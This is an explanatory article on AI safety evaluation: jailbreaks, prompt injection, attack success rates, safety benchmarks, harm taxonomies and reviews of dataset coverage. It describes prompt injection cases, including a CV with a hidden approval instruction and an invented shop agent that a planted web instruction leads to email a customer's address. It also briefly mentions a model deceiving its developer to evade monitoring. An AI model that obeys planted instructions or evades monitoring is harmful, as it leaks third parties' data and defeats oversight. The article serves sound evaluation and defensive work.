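# How evaluators identify harm cases and safety bypasses in deployed language models, and find what safety datasets miss

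## Harm cases, safety bypasses and the datasets that test for them

Large language models generate text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. They run chatbots, coding tools and customer-service desks, and increasingly they work as agents that search the web, open files or send messages on a person's behalf. These systems can cause harm by giving dangerous advice, insulting someone, leaking private data or deleting the wrong file, sometimes by accident and sometimes because someone deliberately made them do it.

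Developers, government institutes, universities and security firms test language models for safety. Much of this testing relies on safety datasets, which are sets of prepared test items, such as harmful requests that a model should decline. A safety dataset with a fixed scoring method is a benchmark. Evaluators run the items, grade the responses and publish a score. The score covers only those items, so a low failure rate can mean either that the system is safe or that the dataset leaves out the requests on which it fails. To tell which, evaluators need evidence from outside the dataset. They get it by counting what datasets contain, checking them against lists of known threats, comparing the wording of items, changing one feature of a test at a time, and studying real use.

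### The basic terms

A harm case is a recorded or constructed instance in which an AI system causes or could cause a specified harm. For example, a cook tells a recipe assistant about a nut allergy, and the assistant suggests a walnut cake. This is a harm case even though nobody attacked the system. It is also an incident if it really happened and somebody reported it. Safety datasets consist largely of constructed cases, which testers invent.

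A safety bypass is an input or sequence of inputs that gets a system to produce output or take an action its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a library's reading assistant might have one rule, standing in here for a serious one, never to give away the ending of a novel. A reader who words a question so that the assistant names the murderer has found a safety bypass, and it is a jailbreak because the reader did it through their own messages.

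Prompt injection means instructions that override those of the operator (the organisation that runs the system) or of the user. In direct prompt injection, the user gives these instructions. For example, a reader tells the library's assistant to answer in rhyme, and it ignores the operator's instruction to answer in plain prose. The result is harmless, but the operator has lost control of its assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that passes each candidate's CV to a model for scoring. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies, although the candidate never had access to the recruiter's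 system.

This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Older software can keep the two apart, which lets engineers completely prevent similar attacks on databases. David C doubts that anyone will achieve this for language models, because they have no built-in distinction between text to obey and text to process.

Model exploitation means using a system's access, data or computing resources for a purpose its operator forbids. A student who gets the library's assistant to do a term's worth of algebra homework has exploited it at the library's expense, even though every answer is harmless. Exploitation is defined by what the person gains, so it can be done through a jailbreak or a prompt injection.

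Prompt manipulation covers both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but sources define these terms differently. The security non-profit OWASP treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection (*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as "direct prompting attacks" and puts indirect injection in a separate category. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a study of published attacks, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security firm Palo Alto Networks use "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive through outside sources. Two organisations' figures for prompt injection may well cover different kinds of attack.

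### Why a model and a deployed system can give different results

Users usually interact with a deployed system, which combines a model with instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. This is usually called defence-in-depth.

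A model can fail without the whole system failing. The library's model names the murderer, but a filter on outgoing replies catches the name and withholds the message. Or the recruiter's model is misled by the doctored CV, but the software around it lets the model only attach a score, and a person reads the CV before inviting anyone. David C puts most weight on limits of this second kind, which do not depend on the model's judgement. One simple version he relays is that a model should have only a party's privileges while reading that party's text. While reading email from strangers, a model would then have no access to tools that strangers should not control. NIST likewise describes designs that assume the model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it.

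A model can also pass a safety test and still create risks once it is part of an application. For example, a model tested on its own may decline every one of several hundred harmful questions. If an operator then connects it to a mailbox and a folder of customer files, it receives text written by strangers, can access private data, and can trigger actions that nobody checks. The earlier test covered none of this. NIST notes that an application can add risks that the model alone does not have, such as exposure of the application's own data.

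Layers of protection also help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of attacks, and a filter misses 10% of harmful replies. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get through. If the filter misses every harmful reply the model gives, 5% get through. Many filters are themselves language models, and NIST warns that their failures may be correlated with those of the model they filter. Only a test of the whole system can show where a given product falls between 0.5% and 5%.

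### What a safety dataset consists of

Suppose a tester wants to know how well the library's assistant keeps its rule. She starts with a list of harms, which has one entry, giving away the ending of a crime novel. She then writes the test items, one question for each of a hundred novels, and applies four attack methods to each question, making 400 attempts. An attack method rewords an item or adds text around it to make the model more likely to comply. A grader decides whether each reply gave the ending away. The grader may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model. The score is a number that sums up the grader's verdicts.

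Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write these parts in mathematical form in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack turns a base prompt P, drawn from a set D, into a new prompt P′. The system L, running under particular settings, returns a response R. A judge J (their word for the grader) compares R with the original P and gives a 1 or a 0. In their account, D stands in for a wider distribution of harmful goals that people might have, and J stands in for an ideal verdict, s, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a company's written policy. Testers want to learn about s and the wider distribution, but they can observe only J's scores on the prompts in D.

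A grader can miss real failures or report false ones. A rule that searches for refusal wording will pass a reply that politely declines and then names the murderer in the next sentence. A rule that counts any confident answer as a successful attack will record a failure even when the assistant names the wrong character and doesn't reveal the ending.

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, and that other researchers increasingly question this. By that standard, a library assistant that refused to discuss any book would get a perfect score. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and a dataset of only harmful requests can't detect it. The recipe assistant would pose a different problem, because the cook's request was innocent and the harm came from answering it badly.

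### The attack success rate

The usual score in this field is the attack success rate:

*attack success rate = attacks that the grader judged successful ÷ attacks tried*

If 20 of the library tester's 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. Allowing for sampling error, the underlying rate for attempts like hers is somewhere between about 3% and 8%. Her dataset has no romances, so she has no rate for them. Another 4,000 attempts on crime novels would narrow the range around 5% but still tell her nothing about romances.

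An average can also hide a problem concentrated in one part of the list. If 25 of the hundred novels are by one author, and all 20 successes come from the 100 attempts on her books, the success rate is 20% for her books and zero for the rest.

The success rate of attacks also depends on how many attempts are allowed. The Help Net Security trade article *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports a rate of about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. How much repetition adds depends on how success is spread across the test items. Suppose a single attempt works 5% of the time on average. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success on every item, ten attempts will succeed at least once on about 40% of the items (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If instead attempts always succeed on 5% of the items and never on the rest, ten attempts will still succeed on only 5%.

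Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts from an existing dataset at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more varied. Researchers who report the best of many attempts are therefore measuring something different from those who report single attempts, even if both call the result an attack success rate.

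They argue that such rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They give the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, because they cover different periods, and adding more patients would not fix this. Similarly, success rates of 65% for one jailbreak and 40% for another support a claim about which is stronger only if the goals, the permitted tries and the standard of success match.

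### The main datasets

Ten datasets come up repeatedly in work on what testing misses. The sizes for HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo come from Iyer and colleagues.

| Dataset | Year | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | A list of harmful requests, published together with an automated jailbreaking method |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | Questions and answers that people labelled for harm and, separately, for helpfulness |
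| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods in one common test framework |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | A fixed set of misuse requests with shared scoring rules, for comparing jailbreaks and defences |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | Forbidden questions with a grader that gives no credit for jailbreaks that yield useless answers |
| InjecAgent | 2024 | 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection against models that use tools |
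| AgentDojo | 2024 | 629 cases in simulated workplaces, where an agent does a task while its tools return planted instructions |
| WildGuardMix | 2024 | Prompts and responses with labels for harmful request, harmful reply and refusal |
| AILuminate | 2024 | Prompts spread over a fixed list of hazards, from the industry consortium MLCommons, for grading chat systems |
| Aegis 2.0 | 2025 | Conversations between people and models, with hazard labels, from the chip maker Nvidia |

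Nine of the ten date from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker and far fewer of them worked as agents, but researchers still use them. In a March 2026 paper cited by Iyer and colleagues, Zhang and Sun test their attack on the two best-known lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, and report success rates of 97.88% and 95% across seven models. The attack alters a model's internal workings, which an ordinary user of an online chatbot cannot do, so neither figure is a failure rate for a deployed system. Iyer and colleagues also include JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, InjecAgent and AgentDojo among the six public benchmarks they audited in 2026.

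AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT mainly test the text a model writes, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the actions it takes. Iyer and colleagues explain that this distinction matters in practice because a content filter can stop harmful text, but stopping a harmful action requires limits on access. Developers can also use the labels in BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 to train filters and automatic graders. If such data omits a harm, both the safeguard and its test may cover that harm poorly, and the test result would not reveal the weakness.

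### Six kinds of gap

Coverage is the share of a stated list of harms, techniques, languages or settings for which a dataset has test items, so it depends on the list. The library tester covers all of crime fiction, half of a list containing only crime and romance, and a small part of a full catalogue of genres. A gap is a part of the list with no items, too few items, or items that measure the wrong thing.

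The simplest gap in a safety dataset is a missing harm, like the romances, and that harm need not be obscure. In *Guardians and Offenders*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 372 studies of harmful content and language models. They found online harassment less explored than slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which they suggest are easier to label.

A dataset is missing a technique when it covers a harm but tests for it in too few ways. A model may decline every plain request for an ending and still comply with a type of rewording that the tester never tried. New techniques keep appearing, so a dataset that had no such gap at release can develop one even if its items stay the same. For this reason, NIST notes that an evaluation holds for a particular moment.

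A dataset that omits a language or group of people does not test how safe a model is for that part of the public. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 benchmarks and lists cultural and linguistic bias among the main faults of current testing. Most of those benchmarks measure ability, so this is only indirect evidence about safety. NIST gives a more direct reason for concern, warning that requests in less common languages may fall outside the data that developers used for safety training.

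Some datasets contain only single messages, each with a single reply, while real use includes conversations of fifty messages and agents that read documents and call tools. The library's assistant might never reveal the ending in any one reply but give it away in pieces over an afternoon. A grader that sees one reply at a time would find no violation. Ni and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks in general, arguing that static items are a poor guide to how a model will behave in changing situations.

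A missing level of severity is harder to notice, because the dataset still has items for the harm and the coverage table marks it as covered. For example, all the items might test for revealing minor subplots and none for revealing the murderer. A yes-or-no grader makes this worse because it gives revealing a trivial detail the same weight as revealing the murderer, so a 5% failure rate could consist entirely of either.

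The last kind is a wrong measure, where the items exist but the score reflects something other than the harm. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a total lack of it with a rule that marks a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply the rule without error, but it has no bearing on safety. Contamination is a common case of wrong measurement. If a model's training data included the test items, a good score may reflect only that exposure. Ni and colleagues list such inflated scores as a problem across the field.

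Writing more test items will close only some of these gaps. Iyer and colleagues distinguish dataset misalignment, where evaluators could add the missing attacks to a benchmark as it stands, from metrics misalignment, where the benchmark would need a new kind of measurement. Attacks that run up an operator's computing bill need a new kind of measurement. In one published example, reasoning models produced up to 46 times as many tokens (the fragments in which models write text) as they otherwise would, but their answers stayed correct, so a grader reading those answers would have found nothing wrong.

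## How evaluators describe and classify a harm case

Evaluators measure coverage against a list of harms, and people disagree about what the list should contain and where each case belongs on it. An invented case shows why. A furniture shop gives its staff an AI assistant that can search the web, look up customers and send email. An employee asks it to compare two delivery firms. A stranger has hidden an instruction on one firm's web page, and the assistant follows it by emailing the stranger a customer's home address. It then gives the employee an accurate comparison.

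### The fields of a record

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), nearly every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, a title, a description, an approximate date, the organisation that allegedly deployed the system, the people harmed or nearly harmed, and the system involved. These fields identify the event, but an evaluator who wants to build a test from it also needs a fuller record of how the harm came about.

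| Field | Entry for the shop's case |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and with what intent | A stranger, deliberately; the employee meant no harm |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection |
| Target | The shop's assistant and the customer records it can open |
| Output or action | An email containing a home address, then a harmless reply |
| Who was harmed | The customer |
| How badly | Unknown |
| When in the system's life | After deployment, in ordinary use |

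Severity is the hardest entry to complete. The leak does little harm if the recipient never opens the email, but it could be very serious if he is a violent former partner whom the customer moved to escape. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) notes that direct and indirect effects are harder to separate than they first appear. For such cases, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues propose in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown and send follow-up reports as they learn more.

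The choice of reporting template also affects who is recorded as a victim. Sidhu and colleagues compared official templates and found that the European Commission's focuses on harm to users, while the OECD's covers a broader range of people and organisations. In the shop case, the employee was the user and lost nothing, while the customer who was harmed may never have known that the assistant existed.

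Most public records lack this detail. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the fields for harm type, attacker's intent and stage of the system's life are optional in the AI Incident Database, and that most reports have only the core fields. An evaluator can therefore learn from such a record that something went wrong, but not which test would have caught it.

### Schemes that classify harm

*AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0 of the benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists twelve hazard categories. Four concern crime: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, self-harm and suicide, indiscriminate weapons, specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice) and sexual content. Each category has a rule for telling acceptable replies from unacceptable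 ones. Under the privacy rule, a reply may contain publicly available information about a person, but not sensitive, non-public details that could endanger their security, such as home addresses.

The AILuminate paper follows the OECD in distinguishing hazard, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a potential source of harm, harm is the damage itself, and risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. AILuminate's categories apply to hazardous content in replies, and the paper states that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

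In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge each question together with its answer, so a harmful question with a responsible answer counts as safe. An unsafe pair can fall into several of the fourteen harm categories at once. The labels for discrimination and hate speech, for example, had a correlation of 0.408.

SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, has 44 narrower categories with ten requests each. It separates fraud from breaking into computer systems, whereas AILuminate has a single category for nonviolent crimes. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) argues that narrow categories let each operator choose what to forbid. One company may want its chatbot to give legal advice, while another may consider that too risky. MLCommons allows a similar choice for two of its twelve hazards, sexual content and specialised advice.

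These three schemes sort text, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has one for sorting events. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) require four things to count something as an AI harm: someone or something that suffered, a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. A driverless train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 doesn't meet the last condition, because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 does, because the car's model struggled to recognise people crossing outside a marked crossing.

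Hoffmann and Frase then classify harm as tangible or intangible. Other people can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or a financial loss. Intangible harms include psychological distress, discrimination and loss of privacy, and people disagree more often about whether these have occurred.

### Schemes that classify causes and attacks

A harm category does little to help an engineer prevent a repeat, because cases in the same category can need different repairs. For example, a leak through a programming error and a leak through a planted instruction are both privacy harms, but they need different fixes. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository separates such cases by entity (who or what caused the event), intentionality and timing. They also describe a more technical scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which annotators record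 what the system was for, what technology it used and why it failed, and mark each label as known or only potential.

Security specialists use several schemes to classify attacks. OWASP maintains a top ten list of weaknesses in applications built on language models, with prompt injection first in the 2025 edition, and a separate list for agents, dated 2026. HackerOne's *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, a security vendor's post about its own product, lists abuse of the tools an agent can call among the categories particular to agents. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, breaks an attack into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the means of achieving them). NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning groups attacks by features such as the attacker's objective and the stage of the system's life.

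Security schemes can omit harms that nobody intended. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, criticises ATLAS for focusing on malicious intent and largely excluding unfairness and accidental failure. The recipe assistant's walnut cake case would be hard to classify under ATLAS because there was no attacker.

### One case under every scheme

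The shop's case gets a different code depending on what the scheme classifies.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Code for the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | The content of a reply | Privacy, if the grader sees the email |
| BeaverTails | A question and its answer | Privacy violation, on the same condition |
| SORRY-Bench | A request that a model should refuse | None, because the employee's request was innocent |
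| CSET | An event and its victim | Intangible harm to the customer, directly linked to AI |
| MIT causal taxonomy | The origin of an event | Human or AI; intentional; after deployment |
| OWASP | Weaknesses in an application | Prompt injection; for agents, also tool abuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | The steps of an attack | A planted instruction, then the removal of data |
| NIST | Kinds of attack | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy |

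Two of these codes are less certain than they appear in the table. The entity in the MIT code could be either the stranger who wrote the instruction or the assistant that carried it out. CSET's general framework counts privacy among the intangible harms, but the version that Hoffmann and Frase adapted for the AI Incident Database has only three intangible types: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. A coder using that version would have to classify the leak as a harm to rights or leave it without a type.

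The first three rows show how a dataset that scores text can miss the case even when it has a privacy category. An AILuminate item is one prompt and one reply, with no web page for the assistant to read and no mailbox to send from. Even if an evaluator gave the grader the shop's conversation, it would contain a question about delivery firms and a correct answer, but not the address, which appeared only in the email. SORRY-Bench grades whether a reply helps with an unsafe request, and the employee made no such request, so refusing to compare delivery firms would have been over-refusal.

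The shop's assistant could therefore earn a high privacy grade and still leak addresses. MLCommons says version 1.0 covers only single exchanges and hazards in the content of replies. Its draft jailbreak benchmark adds attacks but keeps the same hazard list and grading logic. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the consortium also has a group working on a separate standard for agents. Among existing datasets, InjecAgent and AgentDojo are much closer to the shop's case because they test an agent's actions.

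### Where the categories should come from

Most safety datasets are built by choosing categories first and then collecting prompts to fit them. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, calls this top-down. It also describes a bottom-up alternative, in which red-teamers create their own categories as they find failures. Researchers later standardise the categories using methods from grounded theory, which builds concepts from collected examples.

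AILuminate is largely top-down. Its rules partly use legal language, such as "unlawful violence toward people", and settle other questions by policy. For example, the defamation rule accepts a false and damaging claim about someone who died at least 25 years ago. No collection of cases could have produced that number, and a grader needs a cutoff like this before it can mark anything. The grid that Iyer and colleagues built on STRIDE, a checklist of software threats, also starts from categories.

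The best argument for this approach is that a list can include harms that have never happened. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize existing benchmarks for concentrating on known hazards. Their list has 94 risk dimensions, including self-replication and loss of human control, for which incident records would supply few cases or none. When they tested leading models, nearly all did well on familiar content such as hate and crime but much worse on newer categories such as risky behaviour by agents. The tests use constructed situations, so the results are weak evidence of how often such harm will occur, but they do show that a model that does well on older categories may do worse on newer ones.

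Incident records are also a biased sample. Hoffmann and Frase found in March 2023 that more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English. They expected the collection to favour newsworthy harms and to miss many failures that developers caught before release. A list built only from such cases would have the same gaps.

The best argument for building a classification from cases is that people can't list a harm they haven't thought of. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* makes the related point that preventing harm requires knowing how it arises in practice. Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework while annotating about 100 real incidents over a year, and refined their definitions when cases were hard to classify. They also kept an "Other" category because they expected new types of harm.

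Some lists combine the two approaches. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) revised its hazard categories over ten weeks, partly by writing prompts and seeing where the definitions failed. It then compared the result with 17 other taxonomies and found similar categories. This is weak evidence of completeness, because people who read the same literature may omit the same things. For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues merged the categories of ten earlier datasets and had GPT-4 sort the existing prompts into them. Four of the researchers then reviewed every prompt placed in "Others" and added or divided categories until they agreed that no more changes were needed. This review could find a harm missing from the draft list only if at least one of the ten datasets contained it.

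Testing a top-down list against real incidents would be a better check, but only if the categories are narrow. Huwyler placed all 133 incidents he reviewed into his nine threat domains, and presents this as full coverage. Domains as broad as "misuse" and "unreliable outputs" can include nearly any harm, even kinds for which nobody has written a test. If the categories were as narrow as "addresses sent out by an agent", more incidents would fit none of them, and each of those would show what to add. But narrow categories based on current technology go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the methods in use before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the scheme would make old and new counts hard to compare.

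### Whether two coders agree

A category is useful only if different people apply it in the same way, which can be hard. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Scottish football club that used an AI-controlled camera in 2020. The camera kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and record an intangible harm.

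The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases to which two coders give the same label. This flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two coders read 100 cases and decide whether each involves a privacy harm. They both say yes to 43, both say no to 43, and disagree on 14, so their observed agreement is 86%. Each coder says yes to half of the cases, so if their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say no 25% of the time. That makes chance agreement 50%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

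The correction matters most for rare harms. Suppose the coders again agree on 86 of 100 cases, but this time both say yes to only 3 and both say no to 83, and each says yes to 10 in total. Chance agreement is now 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), and kappa falls to 0.22. Percentage agreement is unchanged, although the coders agree on only 3 of the 17 cases that at least one of them considers harmful.

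Ji and colleagues report that BeaverTails annotators agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time, without correcting for chance. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so if all annotators used the two labels in about the same proportions, chance agreement would be close to 51% and kappa roughly 0.63.

Xie and colleagues used kappa to choose an automatic grader for SORRY-Bench. They had people label 7,040 replies as refusing or fulfilling an unsafe request, then compared various graders with those labels on the replies held back for testing. GPT-4o scored 0.79. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.81 after training on human labels and took about 11 seconds for a full run, compared with 260 for GPT-4o. A keyword search scored 0.37. People labelled about 70% of all the replies as refusals, so a grader that always answered "refusal" would match them about 70% of the time but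 have a kappa of zero. One small model scored −0.51 when asked to reason step by step, because its safety training led it to decline to judge unsafe text, and the researchers counted each such response as a disagreement.

Those scores cover only whether a model refused, and coders may agree less about which of 44 categories a case belongs in. Huwyler reports no agreement figure for his nine domains. He puts prompt injection under misuse and leaks of personal data under privacy, so two coders could reasonably put the shop's case in different domains. Even a high kappa would not show that the coders were right, because coders who share a mistaken definition will agree with each other.

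### Near misses and repeated events

Coders also have to decide what counts as a case. Suppose the shop's mail filter blocks the assistant's email. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged near harms, so its editors could include the event. The OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to harm, and the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident similarly, so the blocked email meets neither definition. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers some events before any injury occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a leaked address is far outside its scope.

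Hoffmann and Frase explain near misses with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, because only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. If the junction is empty, the failure is a harm issue, because harm could plausibly happen another time. The shop's filter is hard to place on this scale because it stopped the email at the last moment, but it does so every day, so its intervention was neither lucky nor unusual. Hoffmann and Frase used these levels only for tangible harms in their work on the AI Incident Database, since reports of intangible harms often had too little detail. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

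Evaluators who leave out near misses lose evidence about attacks that a safeguard happened to stop, which is useful for finding missing test items. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. They also acknowledge that wider reporting means more work for companies and for the authorities that receive the reports.

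Repeated events make incidents hard to count. Suppose the assistants of 200 shops read the same planted instruction on a delivery firm's page, and 30 of them each send out one customer's address. An evaluator could count one incident, because there was one instruction, or 30, because 30 customers were harmed. The AI Incident Database allows editors to record similar events involving the same systems as variants of one incident, but the shops might use assistants from several companies. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Counting 30 incidents instead of one could raise prompt injection's share of all incidents thirtyfold if the total is large, which could change an evaluator's view of whether a dataset has enough prompt injection items.

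It is also unclear when such an incident ends. The European Commission's template has a field for the end date but does not define it. The delivery firm might remove the instruction on Monday and the shops might repair their assistants on Thursday, but the stranger would still have the addresses.

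## Reviews that count what safety datasets cover

Once evaluators have a set of categories, they can collect existing datasets and count how many fall into each. Researchers call this a systematic review when it follows stated rules so that others could repeat it.

### How a review finds a gap

Suppose reviewers want to know what the datasets for testing library assistants leave out. They search for datasets, keep those that meet an inclusion rule, and code each one by recording the same facts about it, such as its genre and language. Then they count how many datasets share each feature. If 38 of 40 contain only crime novels, the datasets probably cover other genres poorly.

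Any of these steps can create a false gap or hide a real one. If the reviewers searched for "murder mystery", they would find few romances however many existed. If they included only English datasets, they couldn't discover a shortage of Welsh ones. And if they coded only whether a dataset has any romances, one with a single romance would count the same as one with 500.

### SafetyPrompts

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. They started with 44 they already knew, posted the list as a website in January 2024, and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They found the other 49 by following references in the papers behind those 95 datasets, and then in the papers this turned up. They decided against a keyword search because it returned thousands of results and still missed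 relevant datasets whose papers never mention safety, such as collections of toxic conversations. *SafetyPrompts* appeared at AAAI 2025, a large AI conference.

To qualify, a dataset had to consist of text, be available on GitHub or Hugging Face (two sites for sharing code and data), and concern some aspect of safety, from social bias to jailbreaks. The team excluded datasets for models that handle images or write code. Two researchers checked each candidate, and the team recorded 23 facts about every dataset it accepted.

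The clearest gap was in languages. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, five are each in one other language, and 16 combine English with other languages. One of those 16 covers 106 languages, but its items are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages, so the total depends heavily on whether machine translations count.

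The search may have exaggerated this gap, since it began with what the researchers knew and spread through largely English-speaking online communities. But the English-only share would fall to half only if the search had missed 82 datasets that include other languages, more than two and a half times the number of such datasets it found.

Röttger and colleagues also found few datasets that record people using a chatbot naturally. About half of the 144 were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024, 21 were generated entirely by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Another 26 of the 144 were built from templates. One of these combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 test cases, so a dataset's size is a poor measure of its variety.

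Researchers who write prompts may not think of what ordinary users would ask. Thirteen datasets since August 2023 specifically test jailbreaks. Röttger and colleagues consider these datasets a reasonable match for sophisticated attackers, but argue that they don't capture the risks to vulnerable people who mean no harm, such as the cook with the nut allergy. Their count records who wrote the prompts, but doesn't measure how much those prompts differ from real ones.

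They then checked which datasets developers used when releasing models. In July 2024 they took the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between their answers. The entries came from 29 model releases, 13 of which reported no safety results. Eleven of the other 16 used undisclosed company data, and three of those used nothing else. The releases used only 14 open safety datasets in total, and six of those appeared in only one release. Eight releases used the most popular one, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. These figures are more than two years old, and newer releases may differ.

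The website continues as a live catalogue. Röttger says in *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* that it lists datasets that "loosely fit two criteria": relevance to chat applications and to safety. He asks readers to report missing datasets and says the team tries to update the site regularly. The total of 144 and the percentages based on it only cover datasets up to 17 December 2024.

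### The review of 210 benchmarks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined how benchmarks measure safety as well as which risks they test. They searched major AI conferences and a preprint library for papers with "benchmark" in the title or abstract along with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". They also included benchmarks for systems other than language models, such as a test for self-driving cars.

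They coded the benchmarks in batches and stopped when further batches revealed no new patterns. This seemed to happen after 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to confirm it. This method works well for finding the different kinds of practice, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide to all benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of a risk and whether there is evidence of how it occurs.

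| Group | Aware? | Understood? | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 | A fixed set of known jailbreaks |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 | An automated search for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 | A test on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 | Open-ended tests that turn up unexpected behaviour |

The "unknown knowns" are risks that specialists have documented but safety testers overlook. Yu and colleagues include the greater harm that some systems do to vulnerable groups, which AI ethics researchers have studied but safety benchmarks rarely cover.

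They argue that having 81% of benchmarks in the first group leaves blind spots, because a system that handles expected risks well may still fail on unexpected ones. The count can't show what percentage would be right. Fixed tests of familiar harms let evaluators compare models and check whether a repair worked, so it makes sense to have many of them. But of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 look for risks that testers already anticipate and only two look for risks they can't yet foresee, so very little of this work could reveal a wholly new kind of harm.

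The sorting depends on the researchers' judgement. Two of them tried the scheme on ten items and discussed where they disagreed. The team then divided up all the datasets, and a second person checked each one. They describe comparing labels through discussion but give no kappa. Some cases could reasonably be sorted differently. For example, an automated search for new jailbreaks looks for unfamiliar attacks, but often to obtain a familiar harm. Even if 30 of the 170 known knowns belonged elsewhere, that group would still contain two thirds of the benchmarks.

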